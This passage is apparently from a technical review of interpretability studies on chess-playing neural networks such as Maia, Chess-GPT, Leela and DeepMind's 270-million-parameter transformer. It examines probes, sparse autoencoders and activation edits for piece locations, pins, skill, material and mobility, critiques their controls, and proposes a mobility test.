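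For each concept and setting, the researchers tried 1 to 20 features and factors from 2 to 20, then picked the combination that found the best move in the most training positions. In new positions, the selected features raised accuracy in the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%, while randomly chosen features raised it to 16.3% under the same procedure. Blunders fell from 52.5% to 32.1% with the selected features and to 47.3% with the random ones.

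This is better evidence about whether Maia-2 uses the features than the retrained output layer provides, because its weights are unchanged, including those in the policy head that chooses the move. Features associated with a threat can evidently push the network towards a move that deals with the threat, even at settings where it would normally miss it. The method multiplies a feature's value, which has no effect if the value is zero, so the selected features must already have been somewhat active at the low settings.

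The same property weakens the control, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are zero in any given position. Many of the random features would therefore have stayed at zero however large the factor. A stricter comparison would use random features that are active in the same positions and amplify them enough to produce a change of the same size.

Jiao and colleagues also applied their earlier probes to the changed activations. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.86 percentage points (90% interval 0.73 to 0.98), just inside the one-point margin they had set for "practically equivalent". They argue that the amplification changed how the network acts on the concepts without changing how well it encodes them. The accuracy results roughly support this, but multiplying a feature by up to 20 also makes its signal larger, which accuracy barely measures. The results therefore also fit the idea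 that a low rating weakens the concepts' signals while leaving them readable.

Turning the same features down at the highest skill setting, to see whether the original blunders come back, would help test whether skill works this way. Jiao and colleagues say only that their results mainly support a change in use and that other mechanisms may contribute.

### Which layers respond to skill

An experiment on the successor network, Maia-3, gives a closer look at where a rating can take effect. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. Each layer has 16 attention heads, units that pass information between squares in parallel. He removed the output of one attention head at a time and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. He then averaged the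 layer numbers, weighting each head by the size of its effect:

average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

For example, if a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 5 has an effect of 0.2, the average depth is (1.2 + 1.0) / 0.8 = 2.75. If the effect in layer 5 grows to 0.6, the average rises to 3.5, even though the effect in layer 2 stays the same.

Litman applied this to forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. Much of the change resembled the example. One head in layer 2 kept a roughly constant effect, while for knight forks the effects of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew by a factor of four to eight.

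The shift extended beyond tactics. The best alternative to the fork moved 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper even though its probability fell as the rating rose, so a rise in a move's probability can't fully explain the shift.

In Maia-3, a higher rating seems to add later computations to the choice of a move while keeping an early one. That fits a change in how the model uses forks, but Litman fitted no probes, so it isn't known whether forks also become easier to decode. Maia-2 has only two transformer blocks, which leaves little room for the same kind of shift. Litman also found that quiet moves, which attack and capture nothing, shift deeper. He didn't compare those that free a player's pieces with those that don't, which would be needed to study piece activity.

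## Chess-GPT: material from a decoded board, and features found without labels

Every network discussed so far receives the location of each piece as part of its input. Chess-GPT receives only a written record of the moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learns to predict the next character. If it tracks which pieces are on the board, it has to infer them from the moves.

Chess-GPT is a better subject for a material probe than AlphaZero, whose input already gives the piece counts in linear form. Standard notation marks a capture with an x and names the capturing piece and the square, but not the captured piece, so "Nxe5" may win a pawn or a queen. Counting the x's gives the number of pieces captured, but the material balance depends on which piece stood on each capture square at the time. A linear probe on the text alone should therefore predict the balance badly, and a good score in a later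 layer would suggest that the model had tracked the pieces.

### Probes for pieces and player skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained 8-layer (25 million parameters) and 16-layer (50 million parameters) versions of Chess-GPT, both on 16 million Lichess games. The larger one makes legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, which plays at about 1300 Elo. It can't be replaying memorised games, because by the tenth turn none of the 100 games that Karvonen sampled still matched a game in the training data.

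A linear probe classifies each of the 64 squares into one of 13 classes, either empty or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. For each class, it computes a weighted sum of the layer's 512 activations, then converts the sums into probabilities. Karvonen fitted separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves so that each set could use the "mine" and "theirs" labels that had worked for Othello-GPT. He trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of them from the model's training data.

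Another probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Model | Piece on each square | Player skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Probes on the untrained models classify 75% of squares correctly. A probe can get most squares right without tracking the game, because at least half the squares are empty in every position and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. At 75% accuracy, a probe still gets about 16 squares wrong per position, while the probe on the trained 16-layer model averages about one error every four positions.

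The skill result is easier to overrate, since leaving out players rated between 1550 and 2050 removes the hard cases. When Karvonen first tried to predict the ratings themselves, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained model. Still, nobody gave the model ratings, and it evidently encodes something about them because they help predict the next move. Material also helps predict moves, so the model plausibly encodes the material balance too, but Karvonen didn't test this.

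### Adding up a decoded board

If a probe can identify the piece on every square, a researcher can calculate the material balance from the pieces' values. Each probe is linear, but the whole method isn't, because it chooses the most likely piece by taking the largest of 13 sums. No weighted sum of activations can do that in general. A good result would therefore show that the material balance can be recovered from the activations, but not that it can be decoded linearly.

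A linear version does exist. For each piece p and square s, a researcher could fit a linear regression to a label that is 1 if the piece is there and 0 if it isn't, then multiply by the piece's value v (negative for enemy pieces) and add everything up:

Σ vₚ (wₛₚ·z + bₛₚ) = (Σ vₚ wₛₚ)·z + constant

The result is a single weighted sum, so it is a linear probe. However, the classifier's 99.6% accuracy doesn't guarantee that the sum would estimate material accurately. The classifier is right whenever the correct piece has the highest score, however narrow the margin, but the sum includes the small errors from every square. If each square's contribution had a typical error of 0.2 points and the errors were independent, the total would have a typical error of 0.2 × √64 = 1.6 points.

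Choosing the likeliest piece discards most of these small errors but leaves some squares wrong. For the 16-layer model, the expected number per position is

64 × (1 − 0.996) = 0.256

or about one wrong square in every four positions. For the 8-layer model it is 0.576. If the errors were independent, the whole board would be right in 77% and 56% of positions respectively. Karvonen's earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, reported 99.2% of squares, and a commenter pointed out that this is consistent with getting only half of all positions entirely right.

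The effect on material depends on the kind of error. If the probe leaves a rook on a8 after it has moved to d8, two squares are wrong but the count is right. If it misses a queen, only one square is wrong and the count is off by 9 points. As a rough guide, suppose that wrong squares occur independently and each one shifts the balance up or down by the same number of points. Then

r² = 1 − (wrong squares per position × points²) / variance of the balance

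With the standard deviation of 2 points used in an earlier example, the variance is 4, which gives:

| Model | r² if each error shifts the balance by 1 point | r² if each error shifts it by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| 8 layers | 0.86 | −0.30 |

So a probe can classify 99% of squares correctly and still estimate material less accurately than guessing the average would. The true figures are probably better, because a piece decoded on the wrong square still counts toward the material total.

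Karvonen's scores for each piece type aren't enough to determine how often that happens. For the 16-layer model, the F1 score is 0.998 for the player's own queen and 0.986 for the opponent's. The second score could mean that the probe misses 1.4% of enemy queens and predicts the same number on squares where there are none. If both mistakes occur in the same position, the queen is on the wrong square but the material count is still right, whereas if they occur in different positions, each puts the count off by 9 points. Since Karvonen has published the models and code, anyone could decode the boards, add up the pieces and report the r².

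Even a perfect r² would not show that Chess-GPT computes the material total, because the researcher's program would add it up from the piece locations decoded from the model. The model might not compute mobility either. Its legal moves show that it works out some of what the pieces can do, but to play legally it needs to find only one legal move at a time, not all of them.

### Has anyone tested material directly?

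No one seems to have published a probe for material balance or mobility in a model trained only on chess transcripts. Karvonen probed for piece locations and player skill. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also uses linear probes on models trained on move sequences, but it uses them to recover the board from the last layer.

The evidence is less certain for general-purpose language models. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) fits linear probes for various chess labels to off-the-shelf Qwen and Mistral models. The models are given a game record as a prompt and no extra chess training. The paper lists only representative probes, eight for Qwen and four for Mistral, so unlisted ones may cover material.

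### Editing the board inside the model

Karvonen also tested whether Chess-GPT uses the piece locations that the probes find. In each of 5,000 positions, he identified a piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2. He then subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations at several layers, without changing the text of the game. If the model uses this information, it should choose moves that would be legal with the pawn gone.

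The edit raised the share of the 16-layer model's moves that were legal on the board with the piece removed from 40.5% to 92.0%. As a side effect, the probes became less certain about the other pawns.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, applied the same idea to a 12-layer model they trained on 94 million Lichess games. They used a notation that gives only the start and end squares of each move, so the text doesn't mark captures. Their best linear probes identify 95% of squares correctly, which leaves an average of 3.2 wrong per position. Accuracy is probably lower partly because they took their probe data from the ends of games, when fewer pieces are still on their starting squares. Material is also more often unequal at that stage, so a count from decoded squares may be least reliable when it is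 most useful.

They compared two ways of removing a piece. The first subtracts the direction of an ordinary linear probe. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, trained without labels, that represents a layer's 768 activations with 12,288 features. They fitted a probe to these features and converted its weights back into a direction in the original activations. They also tried a version based on the difference between average feature values with and without the piece.

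| Edit | Average probability on legal moves, with the piece removed |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Linear probe | 88.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder | About 41% |

Davis and colleagues call the last two figures success rates of 88% and 41%, but they are average probabilities, not shares of edits that worked. The sparse autoencoder's 41% means its edits had almost no effect, because the unedited model scores the same. On average, the unedited model gives about 60% of its probability to its most likely move, which becomes illegal when the piece is removed, and most of the rest to moves that stay legal.

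The linear probe's edit left the model's first choice unchanged in 0.05% of cases. As a control, an edit of the same size in a random direction left it unchanged in 98.75%, so the effect depends on the edit's direction and not only on its size.

The failure of the sparse autoencoder is harder to interpret. At best, probes on its features identified 88% of squares and got 7.7 wrong per position, so some information about the board was lost or became harder to read. Davis and colleagues think the main cause is that training without labels can combine unrelated parts of a position in one feature. All the edits also used the same strength, which might have been wrong for the autoencoder's directions. Jiao and colleagues changed Maia-2's moves by amplifying selected features, so this failure doesn't rule out such edits in general.

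#### Why this doesn't extend to mobility

These edits show that the models use piece locations to choose legal moves. Deleting a queen from the activations removes 9 points of material, but the test only measures whether the model still outputs moves for that queen. Legality doesn't depend on who is ahead, so a model could pass the test without computing a material balance.

A mobility edit would also lack a definite board to check against. Many boards, each with its own legal moves, are consistent with three more squares of mobility, whereas removing the pawn from c2 determines which moves are legal.

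One of Davis and colleagues' examples relates more closely to piece activity. After 1.e4 d5, their model assigned a 75.8% probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They then edited the activations to represent Black's pawns on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7. This leaves material unchanged, but White's e4 pawn is now blocked and has nothing to capture. The model gave moves by that pawn almost no probability and assigned 76% to moving the d2 pawn. At least in this position, editing the locations of Black's pawns changed the model's move probabilities for a White pawn. Mobility depends partly on how other pieces restrict a piece's moves, but the model could produce this result without counting either side's moves.

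Edits to quantities other than piece locations can also be tested if there is a suitable outcome to measure. Karvonen added a "skill" direction to the 16-layer model's activations in games that began with 20 random moves, and the model's score against Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. A similar test for mobility would add a mobility direction and measure whether the model's moves free its pieces more often.

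Another test would be to fit a mobility probe to a late layer, delete a blocking pawn from an earlier layer, and check whether the probe's reading rises by the number of squares the pawn had blocked. A similar test for material would be to delete a rook and check whether a material probe's reading falls by 5 points.

### Looking for features without labels

All these probes test for a concept that a researcher chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders and related methods instead learn features from the activations alone, and researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. If material balance or mobility is a natural unit of a network's computation, these methods might find a feature for it without labels.

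Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used chess to measure how well sparse autoencoders work. They trained over 500 of them on the 8-layer Chess-GPT and treated each feature as a yes/no test, counting it as "yes" when its activation exceeded some fraction of its maximum. They compared these tests with known properties of the board, including one for each kind of piece on each square (768 in total) and others for strategic patterns such as pins.

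The coverage score is the best F1 that any single feature achieves for a property, averaged over all properties. A second score measures how well the features can be used to rebuild the board. If a property holds at least 95% of the time when a feature is active in a set of 1,000 games, the method predicts that property whenever the feature is active in new games.

The features found without labels included ones for a player's own knight on f3, for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and for moves that answer a check by creating a pin. Many others reflected only surface details of the text. Because every property scored is a yes/no question, the scores can't be used to test for a graded quantity like mobility, though they could be used to test for a threshold such as "ahead by at least three points".

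The method also favours some kinds of feature over others, because a sparse autoencoder keeps most features at zero in any given position. Material balance is non-zero whenever one side is ahead, and mobility differs in almost every position. Features can't be negative either, so a balance would need one feature for being ahead and another for being behind. Even if a network represented both quantities clearly, a sparse method might split them into many local features.

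#### Features in Leela's transformer

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a 15-layer Leela Chess Zero network. For each layer, they trained one sparse substitute for the component that passes information between squares and another for the component that processes each square separately. Each substitute has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square.

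Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to one kind of situation, from 1 to 5. The features that pass information between squares averaged 3.73 and the others averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

For selected features, Lin and colleagues also wrote a rule for the squares where the feature should be active. Precision is the share of its active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of the squares satisfying the rule where it is active. These are the results that bear most on material and activity:

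| What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy piece that an own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares an own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Squares an own bishop can reach (layer 7) | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| Squares an own bishop can reach (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| All squares, if the predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
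| All squares, if the predicted value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

None of the reported features tracks material balance or total mobility, but the list is not exhaustive, so such a feature may exist. Some features were hard to interpret, including dense ones, which are active very often. A feature for material balance would probably be among them.

The last two features in the table respond to the evaluation. They should correlate with material, because a side that is clearly winning usually has more of it, but a side with equal material and a decisive attack would also count as clearly winning.

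Material and a measure of piece activity could both be computed from the reported features. Adding up the piece detectors, weighted by piece value, gives material. Counting the squares where the layer-8 bishop feature is active gives an estimate of the bishop's mobility. If the bishop can reach 10 squares, the feature would mark about 8.6 of them on average, plus about 0.1 squares it can't reach. But Lin and colleagues don't report that the network computes either sum.

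They did test whether some of these parts affect the network's choice of move. In one position, White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can checkmate by taking a pawn on h7. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. Strongly suppressing three features that carry the bishop's control to h7 reduced the probability to 0.7%. Copying a feature from a neighbouring square to mark h7 as defended by Black's rook reduced it from 28.8% to 9.3%.

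Switching off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 had the opposite effect and raised the probability to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% that resulted from removing the pawn from the board. Lin and colleagues trace the effect to how safe the queen and king appear without the pawn. A piece detector can therefore influence a move through what the piece protects, without contributing to any material total. They chose this position as a case study, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

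#### Features in Maia-3

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to two middle layers of an early version of Maia-3, producing 8,192 features. They described the first 20 from each layer by looking at the positions and squares where each feature was most active. The features are in arbitrary order, so this is close to a random sample.

They give no precision or recall figures, so the descriptions are less secure than those for Leela. In six of the 38 descriptions in their captions, they call the feature not interpretable. No description mentions material balance or mobility. The descriptions closest to piece activity are of a player's own bishop on a strong diagonal, squares that a bishop controls, and a centralised piece in the middlegame. These match the way players talk about active pieces better than a count of squares does, but each covers only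 one kind of piece or placement.

A sample this small would probably miss a material feature even if one existed. If exactly one of the 8,192 features tracked material, the chance of finding it among 38 would be about 0.5%. A more efficient test would be to calculate material and mobility for many positions, add up each feature's activations over the 64 squares, and see how well any single feature predicts either quantity. If none did, fitting an ordinary linear probe to the same layer would then help show whether the quantity can't be read linearly from that layer or the sparse method has split it across several features.

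## DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer: decoding compared with use

Chess-GPT learns from game records without evaluations, whereas a larger transformer from DeepMind learns only from evaluations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained the larger network to predict Stockfish 16's evaluation of each legal move, and they published the weights. Two later studies have probed this network, one for six strategic concepts and one for pinned pieces. Neither has a label for material balance or mobility, but the pin study tests more carefully than the other chess studies whether a decodable concept also affects the output.

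### A network that imitates Stockfish

The input is 77 characters describing the position (including the contents of each square, the side to move and castling rights), followed by one token for a legal move. The largest version has 16 layers, with 1,024 activations per token. It divides the range from a 0% to a 100% chance of winning into 128 equal bins and outputs a probability for each. To play, a program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning, without searching ahead. This version reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs.

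For the training labels, Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each of 15.3 billion combinations of a position and a move. They converted its score c, in hundredths of a pawn, with the formula

chance of winning = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

In a level position, an extra pawn raises the chance of winning from 50% to 59.1%, a rise of about 12 bins. For a player who is already nine pawns ahead, it adds 1.1 percentage points, slightly more than one bin. Training therefore does little to encourage an exact material count when one side is winning easily.

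AlphaZero learned from its own games, so any link between mobility and its evaluation must have come from play. The transformer learned from Stockfish 16's evaluations, and Ruoss and colleagues note that Stockfish 16's network trained on evaluations from an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. Mobility bonuses that programmers wrote by hand could have reached the transformer through these evaluations. As with AlphaZero, an output that correlates with material and mobility wouldn't show that the network computes either one separately.

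The text input also affects the baseline for probes, because it identifies pieces as White's or Black's, while the output is the winning chance of the player to move. A linear probe on the raw board can't convert one perspective into the other, so a fair baseline should give it the board from the point of view of the player to move.

Strong players who reviewed the network's games found that it often sacrifices material for long-term gain and gives king safety high priority. Its evaluation evidently includes more than a piece count, but the games don't show which kind of compensation it responds to. Some of its sacrifices were mistakes. In one game it strongly favoured a rook capture that Stockfish rejected, but one move later its evaluation matched Stockfish's.

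### Six strategic concepts

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that experts chose to illustrate strategic themes. Three of the six themes it used are about piece activity: open files and diagonals, knight outposts (advanced squares where a pawn protects the knight) and centre control. The other three are about pawns.

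They also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-rank pieces shuffled. Experts with ratings above 2200 annotated 40 positions for each theme.

Lomasov and colleagues say they probed the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues, but they describe it as having 18 layers and outputting move probabilities. The published network has 16 layers and outputs winning chances. The recordings Lomasov and colleagues made have 79 tokens, which matches the version that evaluates moves, while the version that predicts the best move has 78. They almost certainly probed the move-evaluating network, and may have arrived at 18 layers by counting its input and output stages.

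They recorded layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 while the network processed each position together with its chosen move, and fitted three kinds of probe:

- **Logistic regression** with an L1 penalty, on the last token only.
- **A concept vector**, also on the last token. It compares a position that has the concept with one that doesn't, and should give the first a higher score.
- **A small neural network** that reads all 79 tokens.

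The table gives accuracies for probes that they trained on standard chess.

| Theme | Concept vector, standard | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic, standard | Logistic, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |
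| Advance of a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advance of f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |

Accuracy was highest in layers 2 and 5 and typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15.

The concept vectors average 82% on standard chess and logistic regression 77%, but the two scores may not be comparable. If Lomasov and colleagues scored the concept vectors by how many pairs they put in the right order, that task was easier than classifying single positions. A probe that classifies 77% of single positions correctly would order about 85% of pairs correctly, assuming its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes. The scoring alone could therefore explain the difference.

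The printed formula for the concept vector also has a flaw. It minimises

λ|v|₁ + the average of max(0, v·z₋ − v·z₊)

where z₊ and z₋ are the activations with and without the concept. Neither term can be negative, and both are zero when v is zero, so the best solution is a vector that ignores the activations. The reported vectors must depend on some extra constraint or on when training stopped, and the paper describes neither.

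The neural probe did worst, scoring 57% to 67% on standard chess. It could have matched the logistic probe by giving every token except the last a weight of zero, so its low scores probably reflect a training problem. A shortage of data is one likely cause. Even if all 1,500 positions belonged to the six themes, they would average only 250 per theme, while a probe on the last token has 1,024 weights.

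Lomasov and colleagues report no results for the raw board, an untrained network or random labels, so it is unclear how much of the 70–85% in early layers comes from the network's training.

### Do deep layers become less human-like?

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network represents human concepts in its early layers and "alien" ones in its deep layers, because the deep layers serve performance. They didn't measure how well the network plays when read from each layer, so the link to performance is an assumption. At least two other explanations fit the fall in probe accuracy.

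The deep layers may encode the same information in a form that the probes miss. The model turns the last token into an estimate of the winning chance, which doesn't require recording knight outposts separately. Information about an outpost could remain on the tokens for individual squares, which two of the three probes don't read. It could also stay on the last token, but along directions where the activations vary less. A probe would need larger weights to read it there, and the L1 penalty discourages large weights, as it may have done in AlphaZero's late layers.

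*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes such a case in a language model that plays a board game. In the middle layers, the direction along which the activations vary most no longer encodes whose turn it is, yet a probe can still decode the turn perfectly. In the chess study, the neural probe did read every token, and its accuracy fell too. But it had already done badly in the early layers, where the simpler probes succeeded, so its decline is weak evidence that the information was gone.

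The other explanation is that the probes detected the best move rather than a property of the position. "Advance of a, b or c pawns" describes a move. If the experts chose a position because pushing the b-pawn is the right plan, a strong network will usually choose that push, and the last token is the chosen move. A probe could then get the label from a token for b2–b4 without any information about the other pieces. A knight's move to e5 would similarly suggest an outpost.

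This would explain the pattern across layers. The chosen move is the last token's only input, so it should be easy to decode in the early layers. By the final layer, the network needs only the move's value, and two different moves with the same value can have similar activations.

The network can evaluate any legal move in a given position, so a researcher could keep the board fixed, change the move and check whether the probe's output changes. An open file is there whichever move the network is evaluating, so a probe for open files should give nearly the same output each time. If the output changes with the move, the probe was relying on the move. A probe on the move token alone, before the first layer, would show how much of the accuracy the move can explain.

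### Shuffled starting positions

On Chess960 positions, accuracy fell for all six themes and all three probes. Lomasov and colleagues report a drop of 10–20%, but in percentage points it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 and averages 7.6. They take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, and say it has not grasped ideas such as "controlling the center provides mobility". They didn't test that example, because none of their labels measures mobility.

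The drop could come from the probes. In standard games, a theme may go together with typical piece placements, such as a castled king on g1. A probe that relies on those placements will do worse after a shuffled start even if the network recognises the theme equally well. A raw-board probe would help here too, because if its accuracy fell by the same amount, the drop would be weak evidence about the network. The labels also come from different experts, who may have applied the themes differently.

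Training the probes on Chess960 alone often gave even lower accuracy, for example 58.9% for knight outposts with logistic regression. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that these positions are harder for the network to represent. But with 40 positions per theme and five-fold cross-validation, each probe was trained on only about 32 examples of its theme.

Playing strength provides separate evidence about memorisation. Ruoss and colleagues tested a smaller, 9-million-parameter version on Chess960 and found that its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539. They don't report a Chess960 rating for the large network.

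Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a different network of about the same size to predict Stockfish's best move. In Chess960 starting positions that it had never encountered, 96.5% of its moves were legal. It chose one of Stockfish's top three moves 52% of the time and one of the top ten 89% of the time. There are about 20 legal moves at the start, so choosing among them at random would score about 15% and 50%. On ordinary test positions, the network scored 79% and 94%. It also played Chess960 less well than programs that search. Recalling stored positions can't explain these results, although some of what the network learned evidently doesn't carry over to Chess960.

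### Pins and a placebo direction

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examines the absolute pin, a narrow concept, in the network of Ruoss and colleagues. A piece is in an absolute pin if the rules forbid moving it off a line because that would expose its own king to an enemy bishop, rook or queen. Pins are one cause of low piece activity, and a program can label them exactly.

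A linear probe detected pins much better than three baselines: the board as a list of 0s and 1s (a bitboard), an untrained network and random labels. A pin depends on three pieces standing on one line with nothing else between them, which a weighted sum of piece locations can't check. Beating the bitboard baseline therefore rules out a simple linear readout of piece locations. Beating all three is good evidence that training made pins linearly decodable.

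The study then changed the activations along a pin direction, the difference between two averages:

d = average activations with a pin − average activations without one

Adding a multiple of d to a position's activations changed the predicted winning chance, often by enough to move it into a different bin. Two further controls weaken this result as evidence that the network uses pins to evaluate positions.

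#### When the bin changes but the move doesn't

One control scored every legal move after the change. The recommended move rarely changed, even though the output moved to a different bin much more often. An invented example shows how both can happen:

| Move | Chance before | Bin | Chance after | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56.0% | 71 | 54.2% | 69 |
| B | 54.0% | 69 | 52.3% | 66 |
| C | 49.0% | 62 | 47.1% | 60 |

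All three moves change bins, but A is still the best. A bin is only 0.78 percentage points wide, or about a twelfth of a pawn in a level position, so even a tiny change can cross a boundary.

Pins can affect the model's evaluation even when its move stays the same. If a pin makes every option worse by the same amount, the evaluation should fall but the choice shouldn't change. The size of the change in winning chance is therefore more informative about evaluation than either count.

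#### When another direction has a larger effect

The other control was a placebo direction for the broader concept of a king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen being on the same line, with or without a pin. Changing the activations along this direction affected the output more than a change of the same size along the pin direction. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so the placebo's effect can't come from a large overlap with the pin direction.

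Researchers more often compare a concept direction with random ones, which is an easier test to pass. Suppose the later layers respond to only 50 of the 1,024 independent directions in a layer (an invented figure). On average, a random change will have about 5% of its squared length in those 50 directions, so its effective size is about a fifth of its full size. The difference between two averages of real positions is likely to have a much larger share in those directions, whatever the label. Comparing the concept direction with a placebo built in the same way from another label removes this advantage.

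The name "placebo" is slightly misleading. An enemy rook in line with the king can matter even when nothing is pinned, so the placebo's larger effect doesn't show that the network ignores pins. A large change in the output isn't enough to tell which concept caused it. Positions with pins may also have more queens on the board or less secure kings than positions without them, and adding d adds all of those differences at once. Unlike with the board edits in Chess-GPT, the rules of chess don't determine how adding d should change the output.

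The study also found that, in both the 270-million-parameter network and the 9-million-parameter one, pins were easiest to decode at one layer, while the changes had their largest effect at another. A layer may still contain information that earlier layers have already used, and a change made in a late layer can affect only the few layers after it. Researchers who intervene only where their probe is most accurate may therefore miss the layer where the concept has the most influence.

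#### A fork detector that wasn't

The same problem arises when researchers remove part of a network. In a 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, switching off one attention head lowered the score of knight moves that fork the king and queen by 2.78 on average. No other head in that layer changed it by more than 0.14. The head looked like a fork detector until the blog post *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* reported tests on other moves:

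| Kind of move | Change when the head is off |
|---|---|
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Knight attacks the queen without a real threat | +0.56 |
| Bad knight move that attacks something | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |

Pawn forks hardly depend on the head, while bad knight moves score higher without it. The head therefore seems to affect the scores of knight moves in general, partly by lowering those of pointless ones, such as moving a well-placed knight away from the centre. This role is closer to piece activity than to forks. The original experiment measured a real effect but tested only moves that matched the head's name.

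### A proposed test for mobility

The pin study's design could be adapted to test for mobility, which nobody appears to have done. The dataset would consist of quiet positions where both players have the same number of each type of piece, with all positions from a game kept together in either the training set or the test set. The label would be the mobility of the player to move minus the opponent's. A linear probe would then have to beat baselines using the raw board (turned towards the player to move), an untrained copy of the network and random labels.

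The next step would be to build three directions, each from the difference between two averages:

| Direction | Positions compared | Held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | High and low mobility | Material |
| Material | Ahead and behind in material | Mobility |
| Total evaluation | Good and bad Stockfish scores | Material and mobility |

Material and total evaluation serve as the placebos. The total-evaluation direction is especially important because the network's output is an evaluation, so anything that makes a position look better overall will raise it. Holding the evaluation equal for the mobility direction would introduce a bias. If one player's pieces can move to more squares and the evaluation is no better, something else must be worse, such as king safety, and the direction would include that drawback.

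The researcher would add each direction to the activations one layer at a time, including at the tokens for the squares, and record the change in expected winning chance for all legal moves. Comparing directions at equal length would repeat the placebo test. Scaling them to equal chess quantities would also help, because it gives a prediction to check. Suppose that in the matched positions, five extra squares of mobility are associated with an advantage of 0.3 pawns (an invented figure). Adding five squares' worth of the mobility direction to a level position should then raise the winning chance from 50% to about 52.8%, while adding one pawn's worth of the material direction should raise it to about 59.1%.

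If the mobility direction has the predicted effect, part of it may still come from overlap with total evaluation. With m for the mobility direction and e for the evaluation direction, the part of m that doesn't overlap is

m′ = m − ((m·e) / (e·e)) e

If m′ still changes the output by more than a random or unrelated direction does, the effect is not simply a general push towards "better". If m′ has no effect, that is stronger evidence against mobility as a separate influence in an early layer than in a late one. By a late layer, the network may already have combined mobility with everything else into one evaluation, so removing e would also remove a real effect of mobility.

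Probes at a later layer would provide a further check. If a change at an earlier layer adds five squares of mobility, the later mobility probe should read about five squares higher, and the later material probe's reading should stay the same. If both readings rise, the change wasn't specific to mobility.

Adding a direction can also produce activations that no real position would, but using pairs of real positions reduces this risk. In the earlier pair, moving a pawn from e7 to e6 frees Black's bishop. The researcher could measure how far the two positions' activations differ along the mobility direction, then shift the first position's activations by only that amount. The researcher could then compare the resulting change in winning chance with the ordinary change in the network's evaluation from the first position to the second. The two changes needn't be equal for any one pair, but over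 many pairs, both should be larger when the gain in mobility is larger.
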